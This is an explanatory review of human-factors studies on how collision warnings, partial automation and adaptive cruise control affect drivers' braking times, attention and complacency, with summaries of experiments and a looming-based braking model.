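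The 0.34 s figure excludes drivers who noticed the braking car and reacted before the warning was due. This is reasonable in a study of how well an alert works, because an alert can't speed up a response that has already begun. But the average benefit across all emergencies, including those where the driver is paying attention, would be smaller.

### When the driver is already watching

*Comparison of Experienced and Novice Drivers’ Visual and Driving Behaviors* (Navarro, Reynaud and colleagues, 2023) reports that drivers who were watching the car ahead braked later with a warning than without one. The experiment was unusually long, with about six hours in a simulator over six weeks. Forty people signed up and 38 finished. Half of the volunteers had held a licence for at least four years, and the novices had no licence.

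About once per hour of driving, the drivers spent five minutes following a car whose speed rose and fell between 50 and 80 km/h. They were told to stay close but safe, as if following friends on an unfamiliar route. For half of the drivers, a warning sounded whenever the time to collision fell below 3.5 s. Unlike real systems, it never gave a false alarm or missed an event.

Drivers had an average of 2.5 near-collisions with the warning and 7.05 without it, a reduction of 64.5%. The researchers defined near-collisions by the same 3.5 s limit. Experience made no significant difference. Navarro and colleagues suggest that drivers kept an extra margin to avoid setting off the sound. If so, the warning worked mostly by changing how people drove before any emergency. The reduction may overstate the gain in safety, though, because drivers who had simply learned the alarm threshold would also have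 recorded fewer near-collisions.

In the near-collisions that did occur, warned drivers took significantly longer to brake than unwarned drivers, whether they were novices or experienced. The researchers timed warned and unwarned drivers from the same point, when the time to collision fell below 3.5 s, so a different starting point doesn't explain the delay. Warned drivers also looked at fewer places, which suggests that they concentrated on what mattered, but this did not make them brake sooner.

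Navarro and colleagues attribute the delay to the mental effort of processing the warning. The car ahead changed speed gradually, so the events were not urgent and drivers had time to hear the sound, check the situation and then decide. The delay may have done little harm, because the smallest time to collision was about the same overall in both groups, and weak evidence suggested that warned drivers pressed the brake harder.

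Selection is another possible explanation, because the warning had prevented most near-collisions and those that remained may have been different or milder. Some warned drivers may also have begun to rely on the system to detect danger, which would be a form of complacency. The experiment cannot separate these possibilities.

It does show that drivers can use a warning system for six weeks without developing a fast, practised braking response. The participants had little practice, averaging 2.5 near-collisions each in half an hour of close following. Drivers on ordinary roads probably get even less practice from real emergencies.

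A 2019 experiment by Gaspar and colleagues on drowsy drivers, which Navarro and colleagues cite, provides more direct evidence that gaze matters. Warnings sped up the drivers' responses only when the drivers were looking away from the road ahead.

In a second experiment by Lee and colleagues, however, warnings also helped drivers who were not distracted. Those drivers faced imminent collisions, whereas the emergencies in the six-week study built up slowly. A driver can be looking at the car ahead without recognising that it is braking hard, and a warning sound may prompt a closer look. Warnings therefore help attentive drivers in some emergencies, but much less dependably than they help drivers who are looking away from the road.

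## What did the 2015 track experiment on warnings and complacency find?

In *How does a collision warning system shape driver's brake response time?*, Ruscio, Ciceri and Biassoni (2015) tested in a real car whether a collision warning system can make drivers complacent. They concluded that reliable warnings helped drivers decide faster, but misleading warnings produced automation complacency, which delayed drivers' visual search for the hazard. They also reported that when the device failed unexpectedly, it led to inattentional blindness, in which people miss something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere.

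The experiment supports the conclusion about reliable warnings much better than the other two.

### Two accounts of one experiment

The article's abstract gives these conclusions without figures. The figures come from Ruscio's doctoral thesis, *Response Time to Hazard* (2013), which describes a track study that is almost certainly the same one. The Traffic Psychology Research Unit's project page, *Perception-Reaction Time*, links the article to work with the engineering firm CSR and the Swiss touring club TCS. In the thesis, CSR equipped the car and TCS provided the track, at Rivera in southern Switzerland. The lights and the surprise obstacle in the thesis also match the abstract, and both works mention an analysis of drivers' facial expressions.

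All the figures below are from the thesis. The article may have analysed the data differently, so its figures could differ somewhat.

The fieldwork is probably several years older than the article. In May 2011, the engineer who equipped the car showed the press at Rivera a study of the phases of drivers' reactions (Balestra, *Studio di ricerca sulla reazione psicotecnica dei conducenti*, 2011).

### Coloured lights and a foam cube

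Thirty volunteers, 15 men and 15 women with an average age of 44, drove an automatic Jaguar around a small closed circuit at about 31 km/h. Sensors recorded the accelerator and brake 100 times a second, while one camera filmed the driver's face and another the road. A researcher in the car manually switched on red, yellow and green lights on a device at the edge of the driver's view.

Drivers had to brake as fast as they could when they saw red. Yellow was a general alert, and green meant that there was no danger. After a practice lap without lights, every driver first met an unannounced red light. Five sequences then followed in random order:

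- red with no announcement
- yellow for two seconds, then red
- yellow for two seconds, then green
- green only
- green for two seconds, then red

Each sequence occurred twice, and the main analysis used the first occurrence.

The device did not detect anything, and there was no obstacle on the road when the lights came on. Drivers braked for the red light itself, so it was more like a traffic light inside the car than a collision warning. Ruscio and colleagues write that misleading warnings slowed the search for a hazard, but the "hazard" in these trials was a light on the device.

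The only real obstacle came at the end, when a helper hidden beside the straight threw a foam rubber cube in front of the car, about two seconds before it would reach the cube. Nobody had told the drivers about the cube. Only 21 of them faced it, because the researchers could not keep it secret from the other nine. The whole session lasted four to five minutes.

### Where the time went

Ruscio measured response time from when the light or cube appeared until the driver pressed the brake with maximum force. Most of the studies described earlier stopped timing when the driver first touched the pedal, so the totals here are about half a second longer. The table gives average times for the total and for three of its phases.

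| What the driver saw | Until first look | From look to easing off the accelerator | Moving the foot to the brake | Total, to maximum brake force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red after a yellow warning | 0.08 s | 0.03 s | 0.18 s | 0.91 s |
| Familiar red, unannounced | 0.12 s | 0.13 s | 0.18 s | 0.99 s |
| Red after a misleading green | 0.24 s | 0.13 s | 0.18 s | 1.18 s |
| Foam cube | 0.20 s | 0.19 s | 0.18 s | 1.28 s |
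| First red of the session | 0.26 s | 0.26 s | 0.18 s | 1.39 s |

The two phases left out are releasing the accelerator completely, which took 0.03 s after a yellow warning and about 0.1 s otherwise, and pressing the brake, which took 0.47 to 0.59 s. Elsewhere the thesis gives slightly different totals for the familiar red (1.00 s) and the cube (1.25 s).

The misleading green light delayed drivers by 0.19 s compared with a familiar red, or 1.6 m of travel at that speed. Most of the delay, 0.12 s, came before they looked at the light. Once they had looked, they eased off the accelerator and moved their feet to the brake as quickly as they did for a familiar red.

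The yellow warning sped up drivers' first response more than the total times suggest. Adding up the phases shows that warned drivers touched the brake about 0.3 s after the red light appeared, compared with a little over 0.5 s for a familiar red light without a warning. Warned drivers had two seconds' notice of a signal they already knew, so they had almost nothing left to decide. But they then seem to have taken longer to reach maximum force, which reduced the difference in total times to 0.08 s.

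By the same addition, drivers who braked for the cube touched the pedal after about 0.7 s. That matches Green's figure for drivers who expect to brake, and is less than half the 1.5 s Green gives for a surprise. These drivers had been braking on command for several minutes and were probably ready to brake again. They were much more alert than a typical driver an hour into a motorway journey.

The times to first look are the least certain data. Ruscio had no eye tracker on the track and took the times from video at 25 frames per second, so the 0.12 s difference between the misleading green and the familiar red is three frames. The difference was statistically significant, and averaging over many drivers reduces the error due to the frame rate.

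A bigger complication is that drivers can notice a light in their peripheral vision. Ruscio later repeated the experiment in a simulator with an eye tracker. Only two drivers noticed the first red light without turning their eyes to it, but more than a third noticed the next light that way. If drivers on the track learned to do the same, the average time to first look depends partly on how many still needed to look.

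### The drivers who never braked

Six of the 21 drivers did not brake for the cube and hit it. Afterwards they said they had not "seen" it. But the videos showed their eyes turning towards it, and some of them raised their eyebrows or frowned. One driver took her foot completely off the accelerator but never moved it to the brake.

In the thesis, Ruscio argues that these drivers were not distracted but needed more time than they had to make sense of the cube and choose a response. The article's abstract instead attributes the collisions to inattentional blindness, in which people look at something without becoming aware of it. The drivers' own reports fit that explanation, but the thesis better explains at least the case of the driver who frowned at the cube and lifted her foot, because she had registered something.

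They probably had enough time to stop. From 31 km/h, a car braking at 8 m/s² stops in less than 5 m, so a driver with two seconds' notice could take almost 1.5 s to reach full braking. However, the helper threw the cube by hand and the throws varied, so some drivers may have had less time. Others may have recognised that the cube was soft foam and seen no need to brake. But most drivers took it seriously. The average maximum force on the brake pedal was 43.5 kg for the cube, compared with 18.5 kg for the first red light.

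The average of 1.28 s for the cube can include only the drivers who braked, so it understates how dangerous the surprise was. Counting the six who never braked as the slowest of the 21 drivers raises the median from 1.25 s to about 1.4 s.

Ruscio and colleagues treat the cube as a failure of the device, but there is no evidence that the device caused the collisions, because no group of drivers faced the cube without it. Perhaps about the same proportion of people would fail to brake for a foam cube on a quiet test track in any car. That proportion is itself uncertain, since six failures to brake among 21 drivers are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 11% to 52%. Even a comparison group of the same size might not have settled the matter. If only one of 21 drivers without the device had failed to brake, the difference would still not have been statistically significant by the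 usual standard.

The device may well have drawn attention away from the road. Ruscio observed that drivers checked it more often after the first red light. But they had been told to respond to its lights as fast as possible, so frequent checking was part of the task. A driver with an ordinary collision warning has no reason to watch the dashboard for it.

### Complacency or a mistaken expectation?

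Before the article appeared, the researchers had described the effect of the misleading green light in terms of expectation. Ciceri and Ruscio's earlier Italian account, *Intervallo psicotecnico di reazione*, labels the green-then-red sequence "disconferma aspettative", meaning that it contradicts what the driver expects. In the thesis, Ruscio suggests that drivers who have seen green filter out the device as irrelevant, so they take longer to notice the red. The project page also describes the slower visual search without calling it complacency.

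There is still a good case for calling this complacency. Drivers were late to look at the red light, as one would expect if they had stopped monitoring the device. If the change from green to red had merely confused them, they should have hesitated after looking, and they did not.

Responses to the second misleading green signal support this reading a little. Drivers had learned from the first that green could be false, yet Ruscio found no significant difference between their responses to the two signals. They may have kept trusting the device after it misled them, but with so few drivers, Ruscio could have missed a modest improvement.

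The experiment may also underestimate how much complacency delays braking. These drivers were alert and trying to brake quickly, but two seconds of false reassurance still delayed them. Someone who has relied on a system for months might be even slower.

Complacency and expectation can be compatible explanations. Ruscio and colleagues treat the reliability of the device as one of four components of expectancy, along with advance information, direct experience and repeated use. On this view, complacency is the change in a driver's monitoring that results from expecting too much of the device.

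These drivers may not have expected too much of the device. Half of the sequences that began with green turned red, so the device needed close monitoring, but drivers had no way of knowing this the first time it happened. The researchers had told them that green meant no danger, and they believed it. They would probably have been just as slow if a passenger had told them the road was clear, and few people would call that complacency.

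Looking away from the device may also not have been a mistake, since a good driver looks at the road when the light is green. The delay in looking back at the device shows that drivers' attention had moved elsewhere, but not that they were neglecting the road. Measuring where drivers looked during the two seconds of green would have tested complacency more directly.

The experiment was also a poor test of automation. Drivers steered and controlled their speed throughout, so none of the driving was automated, and their foot was on the accelerator whenever a light was due. In four or five minutes, they had little chance to develop the trust that comes from long experience with a system that works. A real forward collision warning stays silent when it detects no danger, which gives drivers much less reason to relax than a green light meaning "drive on."

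Another of Ruscio's experiments shows that similar delays can occur without a warning device. Thirty drivers, mostly young men, drove through a city in a moving-base simulator while pedestrians crossed in front of them. In the easiest case, a pedestrian waited in view at a marked crossing. Most drivers (78%) were already looking at the pedestrian before he or she started to cross, and the average delay before looking was 0.06 s. In the misleading case, a bystander on the left stayed still while someone else stepped out from behind a car on the right, and the average delay was 0.47 s.

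Ruscio designed the bystander to be equivalent to the false green light. Part of the longer delay must come from the parked car, which hid the pedestrian until they began to cross. When a pedestrian stepped out from behind a tree, with no bystander to mislead the driver, the delay was similar, at 0.53 s. Unpredictability alone can therefore delay the first look by far more than the 0.12 s that Ruscio and colleagues attribute to complacency.

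The delay after a misleading green light also did not reappear when Ruscio repeated the track experiment in a simulator. Forty-one people took part, and Ruscio compared 21 of them with track drivers of similar age, sex and build. The simulator drivers were slower overall, but they too responded fastest after a yellow warning (1.41 s) and slowest to the first red light (2.19 s). After a misleading green light they took 1.55 s, slightly less than the 1.64 s they took for a familiar red.

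A computer controlled the lights in the simulator, so their timing was more consistent than on the track. But response times varied so much between drivers that the simulator experiment could easily have missed a delay of 0.19 s. Ruscio found no statistically significant difference between the track and the simulator in how the type of signal affected response time. The simulator results therefore don't disprove the delay on the track, but the evidence for it comes from a single small experiment.

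## Is slower braking caused by complacency or by something else?

The drivers who braked late after a false green light may have been complacent, or they may just have believed what the researchers told them. Psychologists have argued over this question for decades, mostly about people who monitor automated systems in aircraft. That debate led to a much stricter test for complacency than checking whether someone responds slowly.

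### Missed failures in a simulated cockpit

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They did a manual tracking task and managed fuel while an automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The routine failed to detect some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch themselves.

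For one group, the routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either low or high. For the other, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people with the changing one.

When monitoring was the participants' only task, they caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. So the failures were easy enough to see, and people missed them because of how they divided their attention.

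The constant condition included automation routines with low reliability, which is evidence against the idea that people simply trusted the automation too much. They may have stopped checking it because its reliability was constant, even when that reliability was low.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) later reviewed the experiments on this subject and concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for a person's attention. A driver using partial automation has hardly any manual tasks, so the competition has to come from something the driver chooses to do, such as reading a message. By this account, a driver with nothing else to do should monitor fairly well.

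### How often should a driver check?

Moray and Inagaki objected in 2000 that calling people complacent blames them for missing a signal. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on the use of the term in safety investigations, quotes their view that the behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

They object that a missed failure is evidence of complacency only if the person checked less often than was optimal. Nobody can watch everything at once, so even someone who monitors optimally looks at each instrument only from time to time and will miss some failures.

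Suppose a driver checks the automation every *T* seconds and failures happen at random at a rate *r*. The driver then notices a failure *T*/2 seconds late on average. If each check causes a loss *c* by taking attention from other tasks, and each second of delay causes a loss *k*, the total loss per second is *c*/*T* + *rkT*/2. This is lowest when *T* is the square root of 2*c*/(*rk*).

A person can become slower to notice failures without being complacent. If failures become four times rarer, the best interval between checks doubles. A person who used to check every 10 s should now check every 20 s, and will notice failures 5 s later on average.

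The objection is weaker for drivers than for pilots. A pilot has other instruments to read, so *c* is substantial. A driver under partial automation has mirrors and a speedometer to check, but otherwise gives up little by looking at the road. A second's delay can also be disastrous. The best interval between looks at the road is therefore very short, and a driver who reads email for 15 s has exceeded it by any reasonable estimate.

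The best monitoring strategy is harder to work out for a real task. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* works it out for a flight simulation with one automated task. Unlike the simple formula, its model gives the same best strategy however reliable the automation is. In previously reported data, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than people in the other conditions, but they became more efficient over time. Complacency should grow as people get used to a reliable system, so this improvement counts against complacency as the explanation. Their monitoring was still worse than it should have been, whether or not complacency was the cause.

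To meet Moray and Inagaki's objection, a driving study would have to record where drivers look as well as when they brake. To set a minimum rate of checking, the researchers would also need to know how often the automation fails on the kind of road being studied and what else deserves the driver's attention. They could then test whether drivers check less often than this minimum, and whether they check even less as their trust grows. Comparing the same drivers with and without automation is easier, but drivers also look away more than they should when driving manually.

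### Obeying the alarm and trusting the silence

A driver can depend on a warning system by acting when the alarm sounds, which is called compliance, or by relaxing when it is silent, which is called reliance. Too little compliance delays braking after a genuine alarm. Excessive reliance is closer to complacency, because the driver stops looking for hazards that the system might miss.

In principle, false alarms should reduce only compliance because they make an alarm less informative, while misses should reduce only reliance because they make silence less informative.

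Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students and later excluded one. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In half of the 80 trials, the gauge left its safe range and the student had to press a key. Three of the four groups had an automatic aid that spoke when it detected a failure. The researchers told students beforehand what kind of mistake the aid would make, if any.

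| Aid | Alarms that were true | Silences that were safe | Average response after a true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.91 s (same trials, no alarm) |
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 0.41 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 56% | 100% | 1.69 s |
| Prone to misses | 100% | 56% | 0.37 s |

False alarms made people four times slower to respond to a true alarm, and slower than people who had no aid. They seem to have checked the gauge before responding. People whose aid often missed failures still responded to its alarms at once, because those alarms were always right.

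People relied less on the aid's silence when it sometimes missed failures. When it did miss one, they wrongly agreed with it only 5% of the time. But watching the gauge closely took attention away from the joystick, and their tracking was worse than with the perfect aid.

False alarms also reduced reliance, which the simple theory does not predict. Students in that group could have ignored the gauge whenever the aid was silent, because its silence was always correct. Yet they tracked significantly worse than students with the perfect aid, even in trials without an alarm. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms lower trust in the whole system because they are so noticeable. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, had already shown this effect in eye movements, with frequent false alarms drawing people's gaze towards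 the instruments behind the alarm and away from their other tasks.

*Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, 2014) found the same asymmetry in response times. Compliance depended only on how trustworthy the alarms were, while reliance depended on how trustworthy both the alarms and the silences were. People's own estimates did not show this overlap, so they may not have noticed that false alarms affected how they treated silence.

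Drivers whose car gives many false alarms may respond slowly to its alarms but keep watching the road. Drivers whose car is almost always right should respond quickly to its alarms but be least prepared for a hazard when no alarm sounds. An experiment that measures only responses to alarms will detect the benefit of the reliable system but not this drawback.

### Alarms that drivers can understand

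On the road, the effect of an unneeded alarm also depends on whether the driver can see what caused it. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, distinguished false alarms, which seem random to the driver, from unnecessary alarms, which have a visible cause that the driver does not consider dangerous.

Their 64 drivers, aged 20 to 35, spent about 27 minutes in a simulator on city streets at 35 mph (56 km/h). Each driver met 12 harmless events, such as a parking car straightening up, and five that required braking or steering. One group had no warning system. Another had an accurate system, which warned of only the five critical events. A third group also got a warning at each harmless event, and a fourth got 12 extra warnings at places where nothing was happening. In each of the last two groups, only 29% of alarms signalled a real threat.

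Drivers braked after 82% of the unnecessary alarms but only 35% of the false ones. Some of that braking was a response to the traffic rather than the alarm. But drivers who got unnecessary alarms braked more often at the harmless events than drivers who met the same events without an alarm, so the alarm had some effect.

The two kinds of alarm had opposite effects on how drivers responded to four of the later critical events, which developed slowly enough for drivers to watch them. Drivers used to unnecessary alarms braked more often than any other group. Drivers used to false alarms slowed down less than those with an accurate system and swerved more often, much like drivers with no system. The false-alarm group also trusted its system least, rating it 2.5 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.3 for the accurate system and 3.8 for the one with unnecessary alarms.

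Among drivers who had no side task, those with the accurate system released the accelerator later than those with no system, which looks like complacency. Navarro and colleagues later found a similar delay in attentive drivers. But trust alone does not seem to explain the delay, because drivers whose system gave unnecessary alarms trusted it at least as much and still responded about as early as unaided drivers.

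Half of the drivers searched for phrases on a touchscreen while driving. These drivers released the accelerator faster with all three systems, including the one that gave false alarms. A warning that a driver partly distrusts can still help if the driver is looking at a screen.

In the fifth critical event, a parked car suddenly pulled out. Neither the type of warning system nor the side task significantly affected how drivers responded. Each driver met this event only once, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but trust may also make little difference when a hazard is that sudden.

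Lees and Lee's drivers got 12 simulated false alarms in roughly 16 miles, a far higher rate than the 0.45 per 100 miles in a road trial the paper cites. None of the tested systems missed a critical event, so the experiment provides much better evidence about compliance with warnings than about what happens when a trusted system fails to warn drivers.

### Other reasons for braking late

Complacency is only one of several ways in which automation could delay braking. The explanations predict delays at different stages between hazard and brake.

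| Explanation | Where the delay should appear | What else should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Complacency | Before the driver looks at the hazard | Drivers check the road less as their trust in the car grows |
| Eyes off the road for other reasons | Before the driver looks at the hazard | Manual drivers who look away as much brake just as late |
| Low arousal | At any stage | Drivers also respond more weakly to signals unrelated to driving, and get worse with time |
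| Lost motion cues | While the driver recognises the hazard | The delay is larger in a real car than in a simulator that does not move |
| Foot away from the pedals | Between deciding and braking | The delay is similar however urgent the hazard is |
| Wrong prediction that the car will act | Between looking and deciding | Drivers watch the hazard and wait, longest when the gap closes slowly |

Motion cues are the feedback drivers get from working the pedals and wheel and feeling the car respond. A driver who only supervises gets less of this feedback. In a simulator that does not move, manual drivers also lack much of it, so automation should make less difference to braking time.

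Foot position should matter least. A foot resting on the floor may take a little longer to reach the brake, but that cannot plausibly explain a delay of a second or more.

A driver who wrongly expects the car to brake may still watch the hazard the whole time, like the driver in the earlier example who expected the gap to close. This mistake is easy to confuse with complacency because both come from trusting the car. But too little monitoring cannot explain why some drivers have crashed into hazards they were watching, and a reminder to watch the road would not have helped them.

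To separate these explanations, researchers need an emergency that the car fails to handle and cameras on the driver's eyes and feet. Experiments without an emergency can still test whether automation lowers arousal or diverts the driver's attention.

### Does automation dull attention or redirect it?

Young and Stanton proposed in *Attention and automation* that people's capacity for attention shrinks when a task demands little of them. If so, drivers using partial automation could respond slowly even when they do not trust the car and are trying to watch the road.

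Solís-Marcos, Galvao-Carmona and Kircher (2017), in *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving*, looked for this effect in brain activity. Twenty young adults who had never used automation each completed six drives of about five minutes in a fixed simulator. The car steered and controlled its speed in three of the drives. Drivers heard a tone every second and pressed a button when it was high-pitched, which happened one time in five.

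Scalp electrodes recorded the P3, a brain response that occurs 250 to 400 milliseconds after a tone. Its size reflects how much attention a person gives to interpreting the tone. The P3 was smaller during automated driving than during manual driving, and drivers also rated the automated drives as less mentally demanding.

Automation had no significant effect on the N1, an earlier brain response linked to perceiving the tone, or on how sleepy drivers said they felt. The task was easy, and drivers responded correctly to more than 98% of the tones in every condition. They also responded about equally fast, even though the P3 was smaller with automation. The P3 also shrank from the first drive to the last, which the researchers attribute to mental fatigue.

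Solís-Marcos and colleagues think the smaller P3 means that drivers had less attention available, or made less effort, because the car demanded so little. But the tones had nothing to do with driving, so drivers may instead have been watching the car closely and had less attention to spare for the tones. They had reason to watch it, since the researchers had told them the automation was not fully reliable and it sometimes drifted in its lane. The low ratings of mental demand make this second explanation less likely but do not rule it out.

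In a University of Utah study, *Driver's Arousal and Workload under Partial Vehicle Automation* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2020), 71 drivers drove four models of partially automated car on two interstate highways, with the automation on and off. While driving, they had to respond to small vibrations. With the automation on, they missed more vibrations and responded more slowly to the rest. The researchers concluded that drivers were paying more attention to the road.

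The brain recordings support that conclusion. Alpha activity at the back of the head, which tends to weaken when people are more attentive, was lower under automation. Drivers also said they felt more nervous. This is fairly good evidence against an immediate drop in arousal in real traffic. It is better than the simulator evidence for such a drop, because drivers in a simulator are in no physical danger.

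This study is weak evidence about experienced owners. The drivers were mostly new to the technology and had ample training. An investigator sat beside them, and they were not allowed to use their phones. More than 80% said they would not feel comfortable using the system without monitoring it closely, but months of uneventful driving could change that attitude.

Attention may also fade within a single drive. Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi (2024), in *On investigating drivers’ attention allocation during partially-automated driving*, cite a simulator study by Greenlee and colleagues in which drivers had to tell dangerously stopped vehicles from safely stopped ones. Drivers using automation became worse at this over time, while manual drivers did not. Psychologists call this a vigilance decrement, and many attribute it to the strain of sustained monitoring. If they are right, a driver may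 watch conscientiously, tire and then miss something without being complacent.

Jalal Eddine and colleagues tested whether partial automation reduces drivers' attention or just shifts it elsewhere. Twenty-seven people drove on a simulated highway for ten minutes manually and ten minutes with partial automation, passing ten billboards with company logos each time. Afterwards, the researchers gave them a surprise test, showing them 35 logos and asking which ones they had seen.

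Drivers were more likely to look at billboards during automated driving and more likely to recognise them later. They looked at fewer billboards towards the end of the automated drive, but their recognition did not get worse. A general loss of attention would have worsened their memory of the roadside. The attention they no longer needed for steering and speed seems to have gone to the scenery.

Looking at scenery isn't necessarily a sign of complacency. The road was straight, no vehicle was in front, and a billboard is close to the driver's line of sight. By Moray and Inagaki's standard, an extra glance there may have done almost no harm. The experiment included no emergency, so it did not test whether those glances would have delayed braking.

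Drivers look away from the road more under automation. According to Jalal Eddine and colleagues, a study by Morando and colleagues found that the share of driving time spent looking at the road fell from 76% in manual driving to 64% under automation. If hazards appeared at random moments, drivers would be looking elsewhere for 36 of every 100 hazards under automation, compared with 24 in manual driving. Automation would then delay the first look at only about 12 more hazards in every 100. Those delays could be long, but an average response time would largely hide them.

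### Do drivers use the freedom for something else?

If complacency occurs only when drivers have a competing task, drivers who trust their cars should take on more side tasks. Two simulator experiments found no sign of this. In Lees and Lee's study, drivers with a warning system completed no more touchscreen searches than drivers without one, and started them no sooner.

Muhrer, Reinprecht and Vollrath (2012), in *Driving With a Partially Autonomous Forward Collision Warning System*, tested a warning system that also braked by itself. Thirty drivers, some with the system and some without, followed a car through a simulated city and could do a secondary task. Drivers with the system had significantly fewer crashes in critical situations and, judging by their eye movements, were no more involved in the secondary task than drivers without it.

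The researchers attribute the reduction in crashes to the system reacting earlier than drivers did, so the reduction does not show whether drivers themselves braked sooner or later than they would have without help. The secondary-task result is reassuring but limited, because about 15 people are too few to rule out a moderate increase and a single experiment gives little time for habits to form. Partial automation also gives drivers much more opportunity for side tasks than emergency braking does, because it frees their hands and feet for hours.

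In *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023) report on interviews with 103 Tesla drivers in 2022. Autopilot was Tesla's established system, designed for highways, and FSD Beta was an unfinished version that also drove on city streets. Both were Level 2 (partial automation). On average, respondents had used Autopilot for about 27 months and FSD Beta for eight.

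Forty-six respondents described complacency with Autopilot, such as failing to monitor it or taking their eyes off the road. One claimed to have gone 44 miles without looking up, which is more than half an hour at highway speed. No plausible weighing of risks and benefits could make that optimal, so if the account is true, it meets Moray and Inagaki's test even without eye-tracking data.

Nordhoff and colleagues recorded no such complacency with FSD Beta. 25 people said that it increased their workload, and 19 said that it increased their stress. One reported 43 interventions in an 11-mile round trip. Another estimated their attention at about 80% of normal with Autopilot and 200% with FSD Beta. The theory of reliance predicts this, because people who often see a system fail learn not to take the absence of a warning as a sign that all is well.

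The interviews cannot show that reliability alone made the difference. FSD Beta was newer to its users and handled busier roads, and Tesla had warned them that it might do the wrong thing at the worst time. The sample was also unusual, since 91% were men, 30% were engineers, and the researchers recruited them through online communities for enthusiasts. Participants also disagreed about whether Autopilot was distracting, and 47 said it made them more aware of their surroundings because they no longer had to concentrate on staying in the lane.

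Some of the behaviour had little to do with automation. A man who answered emails for 15 to 20 s at a time under Autopilot said he used to read a whole newspaper on his phone while driving a Honda Civic. Others had weighed the risk and accepted it. One driver looked away for a couple of minutes at a time, but only on straight roads with a long view ahead, and knew this was against the rules. Innes-Jones, a safety specialist whose work Aerossurance describes, distinguishes people who don't perceive a risk from those who perceive it and tolerate it. Better information about the car's limits might help the first group, but the driver who looked away on straight roads already had it.

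FSD Beta drivers stayed alert partly because the car kept making mistakes. If later versions make fewer mistakes, drivers have less reason to keep watching, and the remaining mistakes become harder to catch. An improved system could still be safer overall if the drop in mistakes outweighs the drop in drivers' ability to notice them.

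## Do drivers brake later when adaptive cruise control fails?

Adaptive cruise control is well suited to studying delayed braking because it takes over most of the braking while the driver still has to watch the road to steer.

Researchers often cite a delay of 1.0 to 1.5 s, which Paula and colleagues attribute to Young and Stanton. In *Back to the Future* (2007), Young and Stanton reviewed research on braking in ordinary cars and then tested skilled and unskilled drivers in a simulator with two levels of automation. Paula and colleagues report the figure for cases where cruise control and lane centring are both on and the car does not react to a braking vehicle ahead, so it doesn't describe cruise control alone.

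The comparison behind it is also weak, because Young and Stanton took their manual response times from earlier data instead of a control group in the same experiment. Engström and colleagues' comparison of manual drivers showed that average response times in two experiments can differ by more than 1.5 s because of differences in urgency.

### The same drivers in both conditions

*How Do Drivers Respond to Silent Automation Failures?* (Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and colleagues, 2019) compared ordinary and adaptive cruise control in one experiment. Forty-nine drivers, none of whom used adaptive cruise control in their own car, followed a van at 100 km/h in a moving-base simulator. They drove for about 25 minutes with ordinary cruise control, which holds a set speed regardless of the vehicle ahead, and then for about 25 minutes with adaptive cruise control, which kept a gap of 2.5 s.

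The van braked six times in each drive. Adaptive cruise control handled four of these events but failed silently in the third and sixth, and the car continued at 100 km/h until the driver intervened. In those two events, and in the third and sixth events of the earlier drive, the van braked at 3.0, 3.5 or 4.0 m/s², depending on the driver's group.

Adaptive cruise control is better compared with ordinary cruise control than with manual driving. With either system, the driver's foot is off the accelerator and the car controls its own speed, so neither foot position nor the lack of pedal work can explain a difference in when drivers brake. The main difference between the systems is whether the driver can expect the car to brake.

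Drivers braked much later when adaptive cruise control failed, measured from when the van began to slow. With both adaptive and ordinary cruise control, they braked sooner when the van braked harder. Drivers took longer to respond to the first silent failure than to the second, so one failure was apparently enough to make them readier for the next. Repetition made no significant difference with ordinary cruise control.

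### Expected and unexpected looming

Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues tested two explanations, both based on a model in which the driver brakes once enough unexpected looming has built up.

On one account, the driver predicts how the image of the van ahead would grow if adaptive cruise control were working, and treats only growth beyond that as a reason to brake. Some growth is normal even when the system works. A 2.5 s gap shrinks from 69 m at 100 km/h to 35 m at 50 km/h, so the van looks larger whenever both vehicles slow down together. A driver who expects this will dismiss the early growth after the system fails without warning, because it looks much like the start of an ordinary slowdown.

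In the second explanation, supervising the system lowers the driver's arousal. The driver expects no looming and gives less weight to what they see, so evidence that they need to brake builds up more slowly.

The second version adds up looming over time. Looming is the closing speed divided by the gap, so the total is ln(*G*₀/*G*), where *G*₀ is the gap when the van starts braking and *G* is the gap now. Apart from random variation and a small correction, the driver brakes when *k* ln(*G*₀/*G*) reaches 1, where *k* is the weight the driver gives to looming. The best fit for *k* was 4.8 with ordinary cruise control and 1.6 with adaptive cruise control. With the correction included, these values mean that drivers brake when the gap has shrunk to about 80% of its starting length with ordinary cruise control and about 50% with adaptive cruise control.

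If the van brakes at 3.5 m/s², the gap takes about 2.8 s to reach 80% and about 4.5 s to reach 50%, a difference of 1.7 s. Random variation in the model makes both times a little shorter, so the typical delay was probably around 1.5 s. This is at the top of the range attributed to Young and Stanton but, unlike that range, it comes from the same people facing the same braking.

A delay that long could easily cause a crash. If the car brakes at 8 m/s² and the brakes take 0.3 s to engage, a driver who presses the pedal after 2.8 s never gets closer to the van than about 39 m, while one who presses it after 4.5 s stops roughly at the van's bumper.

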